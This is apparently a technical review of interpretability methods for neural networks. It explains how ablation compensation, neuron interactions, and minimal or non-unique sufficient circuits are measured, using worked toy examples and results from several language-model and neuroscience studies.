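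There are two ways to measure compensation. One is to freeze a later component at its normal activation during the ablation. The extra loss compared with letting it respond is the amount of compensation:

compensation = loss with the component frozen − loss with it free to respond

The other is to weaken the signal gradually instead of removing it. A made-up example shows why both are useful. A group of neurons, A, adds 2 to the margin, and a later component, B, reads A. In one network, B is a counterweight that always subtracts half of A's contribution, and the rest of the network adds 1. In another, B is a backup that adds 1 only if A falls below a quarter of its normal strength, and the rest of the network adds nothing.

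| Strength of A | Margin with a counterweight | Margin with a dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0%, with B frozen | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, removing A leaves a positive margin, so the answer stays correct and the accuracy curve is flat. Freezing B shows a compensation of 1 in both. Only the half-strength measurement distinguishes a component that switches on when A is removed from one that was already opposing A.

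Gong and colleagues used freezing to confirm that the heads their method identified do the repair in GPT-2 small. After removing the three main heads, they held the identified heads at their normal outputs, and the margin fell sharply. It's best to freeze only selected components, because freezing everything downstream also blocks the components that normally carry A's signal to the output, so the result mixes their loss with the compensation.

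Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose. Their four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of doses and measured the contribution E of 81 later units, which included MLP neurons and parts of attention heads. A unit's contribution is the amount by which the margin falls when the unit takes its value from the partner statement. Within the normal range of the core neurons, it approximately followed an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

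E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection to them. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. Of these, 52 had a negative γ and are counterweights, meaning their contribution rises as the core signal weakens. The other 16 were relays, which pass the signal on. On this account, the response to an ablation can be explained without a repair mechanism, because the counterweights already oppose the core signal in the intact model and oppose it less when it weakens.

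Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range of responses. This is good evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal is nearly gone, but weaker evidence for a straight line in particular, because many smooth curves look almost straight over a short range. They acknowledge that other curves might fit. They also chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and studied only one task, so 68 out of 81 isn't an estimate of how common such units are.

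Their account conflicts with the usual description of GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads they could test there, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant. Both mechanisms may exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As the researchers removed more heads, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the predicted word suppressed it less. The suppressing heads also responded when the researchers cut only the direct path from the retrieval heads to them, as counterweights would. The backup heads barely responded to such a cut, so something other than losing that direct input must trigger them.

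A completely dormant backup is hard to find, because ablating it in the intact model does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one in every measurement that examines components one at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablations.

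### Why ablating one neuron at a time misleads

Let D(S) be the loss of performance from ablating the set S. The pairwise interaction of neurons i and j is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

I(i, j) = D({i, j}) − D({i}) − D({j})

Three simple arrangements give three different signs (losses in percentage points):

| Arrangement | Ablate i | Ablate j | Ablate both | I(i, j) |
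|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Each can replace the other | 0 | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Two steps in one chain | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |

Single ablations understate importance when the interaction is positive. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three main heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Yavuz's 12 neurons showed no interactions above the threshold, so their separate effects added up.

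Checking every pair isn't always enough. If any one of three neurons can do the job, ablating one or two of them has no effect, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. The loss appears only when all three are ablated. Gong and colleagues' method avoids testing every combination, because removing a set changes a candidate's effect by the sum of all its interactions with that set, whether they involve two components or many.

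Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found negative interactions in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The experiment ablated features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active units. The measure was the joint effect on later features divided by the sum of the separate effects:

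R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

The ratio averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples of features related to the same biological process, so adding up single effects in Geneformer overstates the joint effect. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that deepens as more features are involved, but features that can replace each other would give ratios above 1. Each of the eight triples contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so ablating the earliest may already have weakened the others, as in a chain.

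The drop from 0.74 to 0.59 doesn't require deeper redundancy either. If the features have equal effects, a ratio of 0.74 for pairs means the second feature adds 48% as much as the first. If the third adds 48% as much as the second, the ratio for triples is 0.57, close to the measured 0.59.

When a signal is spread over many neurons, each of them can also look unused. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, studied a 12-layer language model with specially designed MLP units. One unit in the first layer separates common function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of log loss. Oskin then removed the corresponding direction from the output of the whole layer, which did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a unit that responds to sentence boundaries, it did 228 times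 as much. These ratios show that the model uses the signals these seemingly unused units point to, but not how large the damage was, since a random direction may carry very little that the model needs.

Whole layers of these units interacted in the same way. Removing them from one layer at a time raised the loss by amounts that added up to about 3.5 nats, but removing them from every layer at once raised it by 5.16. Removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units from every layer raised it by 4.63, so most of the increase from joint removal wasn't specific to the special design.

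### Curves that stay flat and then collapse

Positive interactions among several neurons produce an ablation curve that stays nearly flat and then drops suddenly. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found such curves in 21 language models. They ranked neurons by how strongly their activations reacted to noise in the input, then zeroed them in that order until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons. For Llama-3.2-1B it took four, and the researchers also tested every smaller combination of those four:

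| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Someone who stopped after ablating three neurons might have called all three unnecessary. With a tenfold rise as the tolerance, the four neurons together are a disabling set, and no smaller group of them is. Other disabling sets may exist elsewhere in the model.

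The flat part of the curve is also less flat than it looks. A perplexity of 24.9 is 39% above normal, but that rise is too small to see on an axis that extends to 1.6 million. A stricter tolerance would end the plateau at two or three neurons.

The collapse came from setting the neurons to zero. If they normally hold large, nearly constant values, as Yavuz's neurons did on a smaller scale, the model might keep working with each neuron set to its average instead. This test, called mean ablation, would show whether the model depends on the information in these neurons or only on their usual level.

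A sudden collapse can also come from scoring the output by accuracy. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the margin and nothing else contributes. The margin falls by 1 with each neuron the researcher removes, but accuracy stays at 100% through the first nine and drops to guessing with the tenth. Plotting the margin next to accuracy shows the steady decline. If the margin stays flat too, the researcher can freeze later components. The plateau will disappear if those components were compensating, and remain if the surviving neurons already supplied the same signal.

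## Testing whether a sufficient set is minimal and unique

If surviving neurons already supply the signal that an ablation removes, the network has more than one sufficient set. A complete list of the sufficient sets would show which are minimal, which are smallest, and whether there is only one minimal set. But a complete list is practical only for small groups of neurons. If any six of 12 neurons are enough and no five are, there are already 924 minimal sufficient sets.

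### How sufficient sets determine disabling sets

Suppose that adding neurons never lowers performance, and that a network has two minimal sufficient sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Removing any single neuron doesn't disable the network, because one pair stays intact, so no single neuron is necessary. Removing 1 and 2 together doesn't disable it either. To disable the network, a researcher has to remove at least one neuron from each pair, so the minimal disabling sets are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}.

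A disabling set must include a neuron from every sufficient set, so the minimal disabling sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. Likewise, the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the disabling sets. For example, {1, 2} and {3, 4} each share a neuron with all four disabling pairs, but {1, 3} shares none with {2, 4}. A complete list of the minimal sets of one kind therefore gives a complete list of the other.

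If two sufficient sets have no neuron in common, the network can lose either one, but it needs at least one neuron from every disabling set, even when those sets don't overlap.

Under the same assumption, a researcher can check whether a sufficient set of k neurons is minimal with k tests, dropping a different neuron from the full set in each. If every drop takes performance below tolerance, no smaller subset is sufficient. Any smaller subset is contained in at least one of the k tested sets, so if it were sufficient, that tested set would have stayed within tolerance too.

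### When neurons interfere

These rules fail if a neuron can lower the margin. Suppose neuron 1 adds 2 to the margin, neuron 2 subtracts 2 and neuron 3 adds 2. A set is sufficient if it keeps the margin within 0.5 of its original value of 2.

| Neurons kept | Margin | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | No |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 2 | Yes |
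| 2 | −2 | No |
| 3 | 2 | Yes |

The full set of three neurons passes the one-at-a-time check for minimality because removing any one neuron leaves an insufficient set, yet neuron 1 is sufficient by itself. Ablating any single neuron also disables the network, even though neurons 1 and 3 are each sufficient alone.

Yavuz originally used the one-at-a-time check, then replaced it with the requirement that no smaller subset of any size has the effect. For larger sets this takes too many tests. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, describe a definition that restores the rules by counting a set as sufficient if any of its subsets is sufficient. The minimal sufficient sets stay the same, and adding neurons can no longer make a sufficient set insufficient. But proving that a removal makes a set insufficient then requires showing that no subset of the remaining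 neurons works. In their experiments on a language model, they settle for the one-at-a-time check and call the sets that pass it "1-minimal".

### Choosing the smallest circuit does not make it unique

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a short proof that a preference for small circuits can't always narrow the choice to one. The proof uses a network whose input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Neurons A and B both copy X, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets the neurons outside it to 0 and measures how often the circuit's output differs from the full network's.

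| Circuit | Error on normal inputs | Error when A is set to 1 | Error when B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons | p | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| B | 0 | 1 − p | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On normal inputs, three circuits are perfect, and A and B tie for smallest. Swapping the two neurons leaves the network unchanged, so we can't choose between them using any criterion that treats them alike.

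The last two columns add interventions on single neurons. When A is set to 1, the network outputs 1 for every input. Circuit B leaves A out, so it still outputs X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. Circuit A fails in the same way when B is set to 1. Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network every time. Single ablations also distinguish the circuits. With A set to 0, the network still outputs X because of B, while circuit A outputs 0 for every input.

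The added tests make the answer unique by selecting the largest circuit rather than one of the two smallest. They identify the neurons that can affect the output, but the original question was how few neurons are enough. The correct answer to that question is "either A or B", and the paper recommends reporting all the equally good explanations in such cases. It also acknowledges that researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates in a large network, where backup pathways may operate only in some contexts.

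### Counting circuits in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to test circuits exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They defined a circuit as a choice of neurons and connections between them, and found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly.

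The 85 circuits use at most 49 different sets of neurons, since a circuit needs at least one neuron from each hidden layer and there are only 7 × 7 ways to choose them. Some of the circuits must therefore have the same neurons but different connections. The circuits also aren't necessarily minimal, since a perfect circuit may stay perfect when it gains a connection.

Méloux and colleagues also counted the ways of reading each circuit as a combination of logic gates, and found an average of 536 per circuit. They then repeated the experiment with different logic gates and larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpreted circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are underestimates because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. Training a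 network on several gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem beyond logic gates, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They tested its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each circuit also works with the unchanged earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many. They report that preferring sparse circuits didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

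Yavuz cites similar evidence from large language models. In a 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues found several structurally different circuits for the same task, including a very sparse one in which no single connection was necessary.

### Twelve neurons that can change an answer

In a study of three small language models, Yavuz tested only 12 MLP neurons at a time, few enough to enumerate all 4,096 subsets. The models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the correct final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz recorded the neurons' activations on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied them into the run on the full question. The answer "flips" if the model then prefers Simba to Scar.

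| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Size of the smallest flipping subset, by question | Questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 7 |

Copying activations into 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Copying them into the full group flipped the answers to 28 questions, and a smaller subset was enough for each one. For 17 of those questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

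Two disjoint flipping subsets are a sign that the right answer is vulnerable to changes in either one, not that the model stores the answer twice. Each is a disabling set, because changing it destroys the right answer. If changing more neurons never restores that answer, then any set of neurons that preserves it while the others change must include at least one neuron from each subset.

Whether two disjoint subsets of neurons can each flip the answer depends heavily on the original margin, even when each neuron's effect stays the same. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. With a margin of 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so there are two disjoint subsets of five. With a margin of 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two subsets of nine share at least six.

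Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The sizes in the table are the smallest within the chosen 12 neurons, but smaller subsets may exist elsewhere in the model. Yavuz chose six of the 12 for their measured individual effects and the rest by a gradient-based estimate, so the selection probably missed neurons that matter only in combination. The flips also don't show that the neurons specifically encode the intermediate step. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question typically lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect may be general disruption.

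### Six neurons for words after "an"

Shilov and colleagues test for necessity and sufficiency separately, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the model's probability for each possible next word and q is its probability after an ablation, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

which is zero if the ablation changes nothing. For a group of neurons spread over several layers, they run three tests:

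| Test | MLP neurons set to zero | Divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All others in the same layers | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All in those layers, including the group | At least 0.7 |

The last two tests leave intact a few "always-on" neurons, which are among the most important for more than 20% of prompts. Testing layer necessity matters because any group of neurons will pass the sufficiency test if its layers contribute nothing to the prediction. Attention and all the other layers keep running during the tests, so passing the sufficiency test shows only that a group can replace the MLP neurons in its own layers.

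The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" are in six layers that contain 86,016 MLP neurons in total. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", keeping only these six and four always-on neurons gave a median divergence of 0.053. Zeroing the six gave 4.99, but zeroing every neuron in these layers except the always-on ones gave 3.15. Removing more neurons raised the divergence less, which would be impossible if keeping extra neurons never made the prediction worse. Some of the other neurons in these layers apparently push the prediction in the wrong direction once the six are gone.

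Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts. They kept the other MLP neurons in those layers at zero, except for the always-on ones. The table identifies neurons by their layer.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| All except 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
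| All except 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

At a tolerance of 0.2, neurons 14 and 5 are a smallest sufficient set, since neuron 14 is the best single neuron and isn't enough alone. They are also a minimal disabling set within the group, because removing both exceeds the tolerance but removing either one doesn't. Neurons 5 and 12 are at the limit, so a slightly looser tolerance would make them a second sufficient pair. At a tolerance of 0.7, neuron 14 is enough by itself.

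So a group can pass all three tests and still be three times larger than necessary. By contrast, removing one particular neuron from a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups by looking for neurons that were often important on the same prompts. For 10.3% of held-out prompts, at least one group of up to 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer. As a baseline, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. In a smaller comparison, the real groups covered about 10% of prompts and the shuffled ones about 3%. Most of the coverage isn't due to chance, but the method leaves almost 90% of prompts unexplained. The model's predictions on those prompts may depend on many neurons, or on small groups that the search missed.

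### Scoring what is inside and outside the circuit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score the neurons in a circuit and the neurons outside it. Let m(C) be the margin when only the neurons in circuit C keep their normal activations and the others take their average values. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

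where "rest" means all the neurons outside C. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the neurons outside it should contribute nothing on their own.

Researchers studied how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". They ranked MLP neurons by a gradient-based estimate of importance and kept the top k. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The researchers counted a neuron separately at each word position, so there may be fewer distinct neurons.

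The number of neurons also depends on the method. An older way of estimating importance needed more neurons to reach the same scores. Measuring the outputs of the MLP blocks instead of the activations inside them made the circuits about 100 times larger. The count of 200 is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest set for this task, and a better ranking might lower it.

A completeness score near 0 means the circuit is disabling, so no second sufficient set can lie entirely outside it unless interference hides one. But good scores on both measures don't establish minimality. In the example with sufficient sets {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the minimal set {1, 2} has the worst possible completeness score because neurons 3 and 4 can do the whole task. The set {1, 2, 3} scores perfectly on both measures, although it would be sufficient without neuron 3. When a network contains spare copies,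 aiming for completeness can add neurons that a search for a minimal set would remove.

### Unique at one tolerance but not at another

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, searched for sufficient sets in a published simulation of a fruit fly's nerve cord. The simulation has 4,604 neurons, and stimulating one of them produces the rhythmic motor activity of walking. The researchers always kept that neuron and the 144 motor neurons, and looked for a small set among the remaining 4,459. An earlier paper had reported that three were enough.

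The table shows the average loss of rhythm, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 32 settings of the simulation's parameters that the search had not used.

| Additional neurons kept | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.912 |
| 277, 617 and 1167 (the published set) | 0.017 |
| Any two of the published set | 0.912 |
| 277, 617 and 86 | 0.078 |
| A different set of four | 0.090 |
| 277, 617, 1167 and 86 | 0.0004 |

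At a tolerance of 0.05, the published set is the only minimal one the researchers found. At 0.10, there are at least three sufficient sets of three or four neurons. At 0.01, the published set would fail, but adding neuron 86 would bring the loss within tolerance. The uniqueness claim covers only the sets they tested, and there are about 14.8 billion ways to choose three neurons from 4,459.

Mahdavi and colleagues describe each of the three published neurons as necessary within the deletions they tested, but every member of a minimal set is necessary in this sense by definition. Testing whether neuron 1167 is necessary for the simulation would require removing it from the full network. At a tolerance of 0.10 it isn't necessary, because neuron 86 can replace it.

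Their search method tries to remove a large block of neurons at once. If that fails, it splits the block and tests the parts, so it can discard thousands of irrelevant neurons in a few steps. Of seven runs from random starting points, five reached a set of three neurons after 66 to 97 tests. Three of those runs found the published set, and the other two found neurons 277, 617 and 86. The remaining two runs stopped at 174 and 3,901 neurons, so someone who ran the search only once could have concluded that the simulation needs most of its neurons.

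During the search, neurons 277, 617 and 86 had a loss of 0.041, which would have made them a second solution at a tolerance of 0.05. But the loss rose to 0.078, above that tolerance, when Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the test with greater numerical precision and new parameter settings.

### Searching for the whole family

A search that rewards small size tends to find only one smallest set. Tsui and colleagues instead train a model to propose many sets at once, and reward each proposal for what it adds to the others. Their method relies on the fact that, without interference, any set containing a sufficient set is also sufficient, so each successful proposal "covers" all the larger sets that contain it. A proposal of size s has a coverage of 0.7^s, so smaller sets cover more, and its reward is the part of its coverage that no other proposal provides.

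In a batch containing {1, 2} and {3, 4}, each set has a coverage of 0.49. Their coverage overlaps on the sets that contain all four neurons, which account for 0.24, so each receives a reward of 0.25. If the model had proposed {1, 2, 3} alongside {1, 2}, the larger set would have received no reward. A sufficient set with different neurons can receive a reward even if it isn't the smallest.

Tsui and colleagues tested their method on logical formulas with 14 variables and an average of 18.1 minimal sufficient sets. It found 12.1 of them on average. The best of the other learning methods found 4.3, and an ordinary method with a penalty on size found 1.3.

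They then applied it to Qwen3-1.7B on multiple-choice questions, with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the 476 units. A circuit was sufficient if replacing the activations outside it with those from another question caused less than 20% of the divergence caused by replacing all activations. For three school and university subjects, they showed families of 14, 10 and 8 circuits, with median sizes of 55, 67 and 49 units. The circuits in each family shared few units. Only 7 of the 189 units in the first family appeared in all 14 circuits, compared with 15 of 230 in all circuits of the second family and 10 of 136 in the third.

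Units that appear in every circuit found so far may be necessary, but finding more circuits can only shorten that list. Ablating each of the seven shared units separately in the otherwise intact model would test necessity directly. If the model still performs within tolerance without one of them, the remaining units form a sufficient circuit that doesn't include it.

### What to do when full enumeration is impossible

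For a layer with hundreds or thousands of neurons, a researcher can combine these methods:

1. Start with all the neurons and go through them in random order, removing each one if performance stays within tolerance. Repeat this with many different orders.
2. Retest each surviving set on new data. Then try dropping its neurons again, because interference can make a neuron removable that wasn't before. If the set has about 12 neurons or fewer, test all its subsets.
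3. Compare the surviving sets. Ablate every neuron that they all share, one at a time, in the otherwise intact network.
4. Ban a set that has already turned up and search the remaining neurons. If they aren't sufficient, ban the set's neurons one at a time instead, and repeat the search each time.

Random orders are more likely to lead to small sets than to large ones. In the original four-neuron layer, where neurons 1 and 2 are duplicates and neurons 3 and 4 determine the tense together, neurons 3 and 4 survive only if the order begins with both duplicates. One order in six does, so ten random orders have a 16% chance of missing this set. Even if 30 random orders all lead to the same set, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that another random order has less than a 10% chance of leading to a different one.

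Banning neurons finds sufficient sets that random orders rarely reach. With probes, banning an entire set is equivalent to the complement test, which can miss other sufficient sets that share neurons with it. Banning one neuron at a time can find these overlapping sets. For example, if the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, banning only neuron 1 leaves {2, 3} intact.

Without interference, a researcher can sometimes prove that the list of minimal sufficient sets is complete. The researcher finds every minimal set of neurons that includes at least one neuron from each sufficient set found so far, then removes each of these sets separately from the full network. If performance stays within tolerance after any removal, the remaining neurons contain a new sufficient set, which pruning will find. If every removal pushes performance outside tolerance, there are no more minimal sufficient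 sets.

Suppose the search has found only {1, 2} in the example with {3, 4}. Removing neuron 1 leaves performance intact, and pruning the remaining neurons gives {3, 4}. Four minimal removals now include a neuron from each set, and all four are disabling, so the list is complete. But the number of removals to test grows quickly, reaching 1,728 for three disjoint sets of 12 neurons each.

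## Four artificial layers with similar plateaus and the tests that separate them

Artificial layers make it easier to tell whether a test has given the right answer because, unlike in a real network, we know in advance which neurons carry the information. In each of the four layers below, a linear probe on all 100 neurons is about 96% accurate, and a probe on a small selected subset does nearly as well. Layer A is the only one where no neurons outside that subset carry the label.

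### The calculation

Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The activation vector is y·a plus Gaussian noise, where a lists the signal in each neuron and S is the covariance matrix of the noise. The best linear probe uses the weights S⁻¹a and predicts +1 if the weighted sum is positive. That sum averages aᵀS⁻¹a for one label and −aᵀS⁻¹a for the other, and its variance is also aᵀS⁻¹a. Each average is therefore √(aᵀS⁻¹a) standard deviations from zero, which gives

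accuracy = Φ(√(aᵀS⁻¹a))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, state the same result as an error rate and note that no classifier can do better under these assumptions.

Every informative neuron has a signal of 0.8 and a noise variance of 1, so one neuron alone is Φ(0.8) = 78.8% accurate. The layers differ in how they combine such neurons:

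- Layer A has 5 informative neurons with independent noise and 95 neurons of pure noise. Each informative neuron adds 0.64 to aᵀS⁻¹a, so all five together give Φ(√3.2) = 96.3%.
- Layer B has 20 exact copies of each of those 5 informative neurons. One neuron from each group gives 96.3%, but five copies of the same neuron give only 78.8%.
- Layer C has 100 informative neurons, and the noise in every pair has a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for shared noise, aᵀS⁻¹a is 0.64n/(1 + 0.2(n − 1)) for n neurons, which also approaches 3.2.
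- Layer D has 100 informative neurons with independent noise, but 3.7% of the labels are wrong. Even a perfect probe would agree with only 96.3% of them.

The error rate in layer D is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set.

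The table gives accuracy in percent. For layers A and B, it shows accuracy for an ideal ranking, which picks the informative neurons first and avoids copies, and average accuracy over random subsets. In C and D all neurons are alike, so the order makes no difference.

| Neurons | A, ranked | A, random | B, ranked | B, random | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.3 | 56.8 | 96.3 | 92.6 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
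| 10 | 96.3 | 62.7 | 96.3 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 95.8 |
| 20 | 96.3 | 72.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| 100 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.3 |

At a tolerance of half a percentage point, the plateau begins at 5 neurons in A and B, 37 in C and 11 in D. Layer A is easy to recognise from its random curve, but the random curves of B and D differ by less than half a point at every size in the table. Ranking the neurons might not separate B and D either. Difference of class means, for example, gives all the neurons in B the same score, so the ranked curve for B could look like the random one.

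### Three tests and their results

The complement test deletes the first 5 neurons from A and B, or the first 20 from C and D. The next test measures the correlation between neurons across inputs with the same label. The last test cuts the signal from 0.8 to 0.2 and plots the curve again.

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the remaining neurons | 50.0% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
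| Correlation within a class | 0 | 1 within groups, 0 between them | 0.2 | 0 with correct labels, 0.08 with the recorded ones |
| Weaker signal, 5 neurons | 67.3% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| Weaker signal, 20 neurons | 67.3% | 67.3% | 65.8% | 79.1% |
| Weaker signal, 100 neurons | 67.3% | 67.3% | 66.9% | 94.2% |

#### Removing the selected neurons

Accuracy falls to chance only in layer A. Even there, whether the minimal sufficient set is unique depends on the tolerance. Dropping any one of the five informative neurons lowers accuracy to 94.5%, so at a tolerance of half a point all five are necessary. At a tolerance of 2 points, any four are enough, and the layer has five minimal sufficient sets.

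Testing whether an ablation removed information requires retraining the probe on the ablated activations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed language-related dimensions from the activations of several models and compared the original probe with a retrained one. In one model, the original probe was 92.5% accurate after the removal of 10 dimensions but 99.5% accurate after the removal of 100. Retrained probes stayed above 99.7% in every condition. The drop at 10 dimensions therefore came from the original probe's weights, not from a loss of information.

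A small dataset can make the remaining neurons look worse than they are. Wang and Jiang derived a formula for how much accuracy a standard linear classifier loses when it has to estimate the class averages and covariances from data. By this formula, with 200 training items, the 80 remaining neurons in layer C score 89.8% and the 20 selected neurons score 93.6%, although the 80 carry more information. With 2,000 items, the 80 score 95.5% and the 20 score 94.8%.

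Estimating the information directly, without training a probe, can produce the opposite error. The squared separation between the classes is d² = 4aᵀS⁻¹a, and the accuracy is Φ(d/2). Suppose a researcher inserts averages and covariances from 100 items per class into this formula for the 95 pure-noise neurons in layer A. The estimate of d² will be about 3.7, which corresponds to an accuracy of 83%, when the truth is 50%. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, derived a correction for Gaussian noise:

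d²_corrected = d²_estimated (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/T

where N is the number of neurons and T the number of items per class. On average, this gives zero for the noise neurons. In their simulation of 50 neurons, a trained decoder needed about 25 times as many trials per stimulus as neurons to recover 90% of the information, while the corrected formula was more accurate whenever there were more trials than neurons.

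#### Measuring the correlations

Layers B and C have nearly the same average correlation. In B, each neuron has 19 copies among the other 99 neurons, so the average is 0.19, compared with 0.20 in C. Plotting the individual correlations separates the two layers, because those in B are all 0 or 1.

Low correlations are harder to measure. Heller and David (2022), in *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy*, simulated 100 neurons and found that, with a little over 100 trials, estimates of a true covariance of 0.04 had a standard deviation of about 0.14. An estimate from a single pair is therefore almost useless for telling 0.08 from 0 or 0.2, but an average over thousands of pairs is much more precise.

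The 0.08 in layer D comes entirely from the wrong labels. An input with the wrong label shifts every neuron towards the other class at once, which looks like shared noise. Wrong labels also make the shuffling test for shared noise unreliable. After shuffling, a probe on all 100 neurons is almost 100% accurate in B, C and D, so a plateau that disappears after shuffling may come from copies, shared noise or wrong labels.

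#### Weakening the signal

In A and B, neurons beyond the first five add nothing at any signal strength. In C, 20 neurons provide 83% of the limit on aᵀS⁻¹a whether the signal is strong or weak, so with a weaker signal the curve levels off in about the same way, but at a lower accuracy. The curve for D keeps rising when the signal is weaker because each neuron adds new information, which the ceiling had hidden.

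How the signal is weakened matters, because adding independent noise to every neuron makes the exact copies in B differ from each other and dilutes the shared noise in C. With added noise of variance 15, five neurons in B still give 67.3% accuracy, but all 100 give 91%. Layer C also rises to 91%, so the shape of the curve doesn't distinguish either layer from D.

Harder inputs or finer labels make a better test. Kafashan and colleagues came close to the ideal test by showing mice moving stripes at 10% and 25% contrast. For most neurons, the higher contrast changed baseline activity and response size but had no appreciable effect on noise correlations. In sessions where the estimated limit on information tripled, a population large enough to provide 95% of the limit at low contrast would still have provided 93% of the limit at high contrast. As in layer C, the number of neurons needed barely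 depended on signal strength.

### The order in which to run the tests

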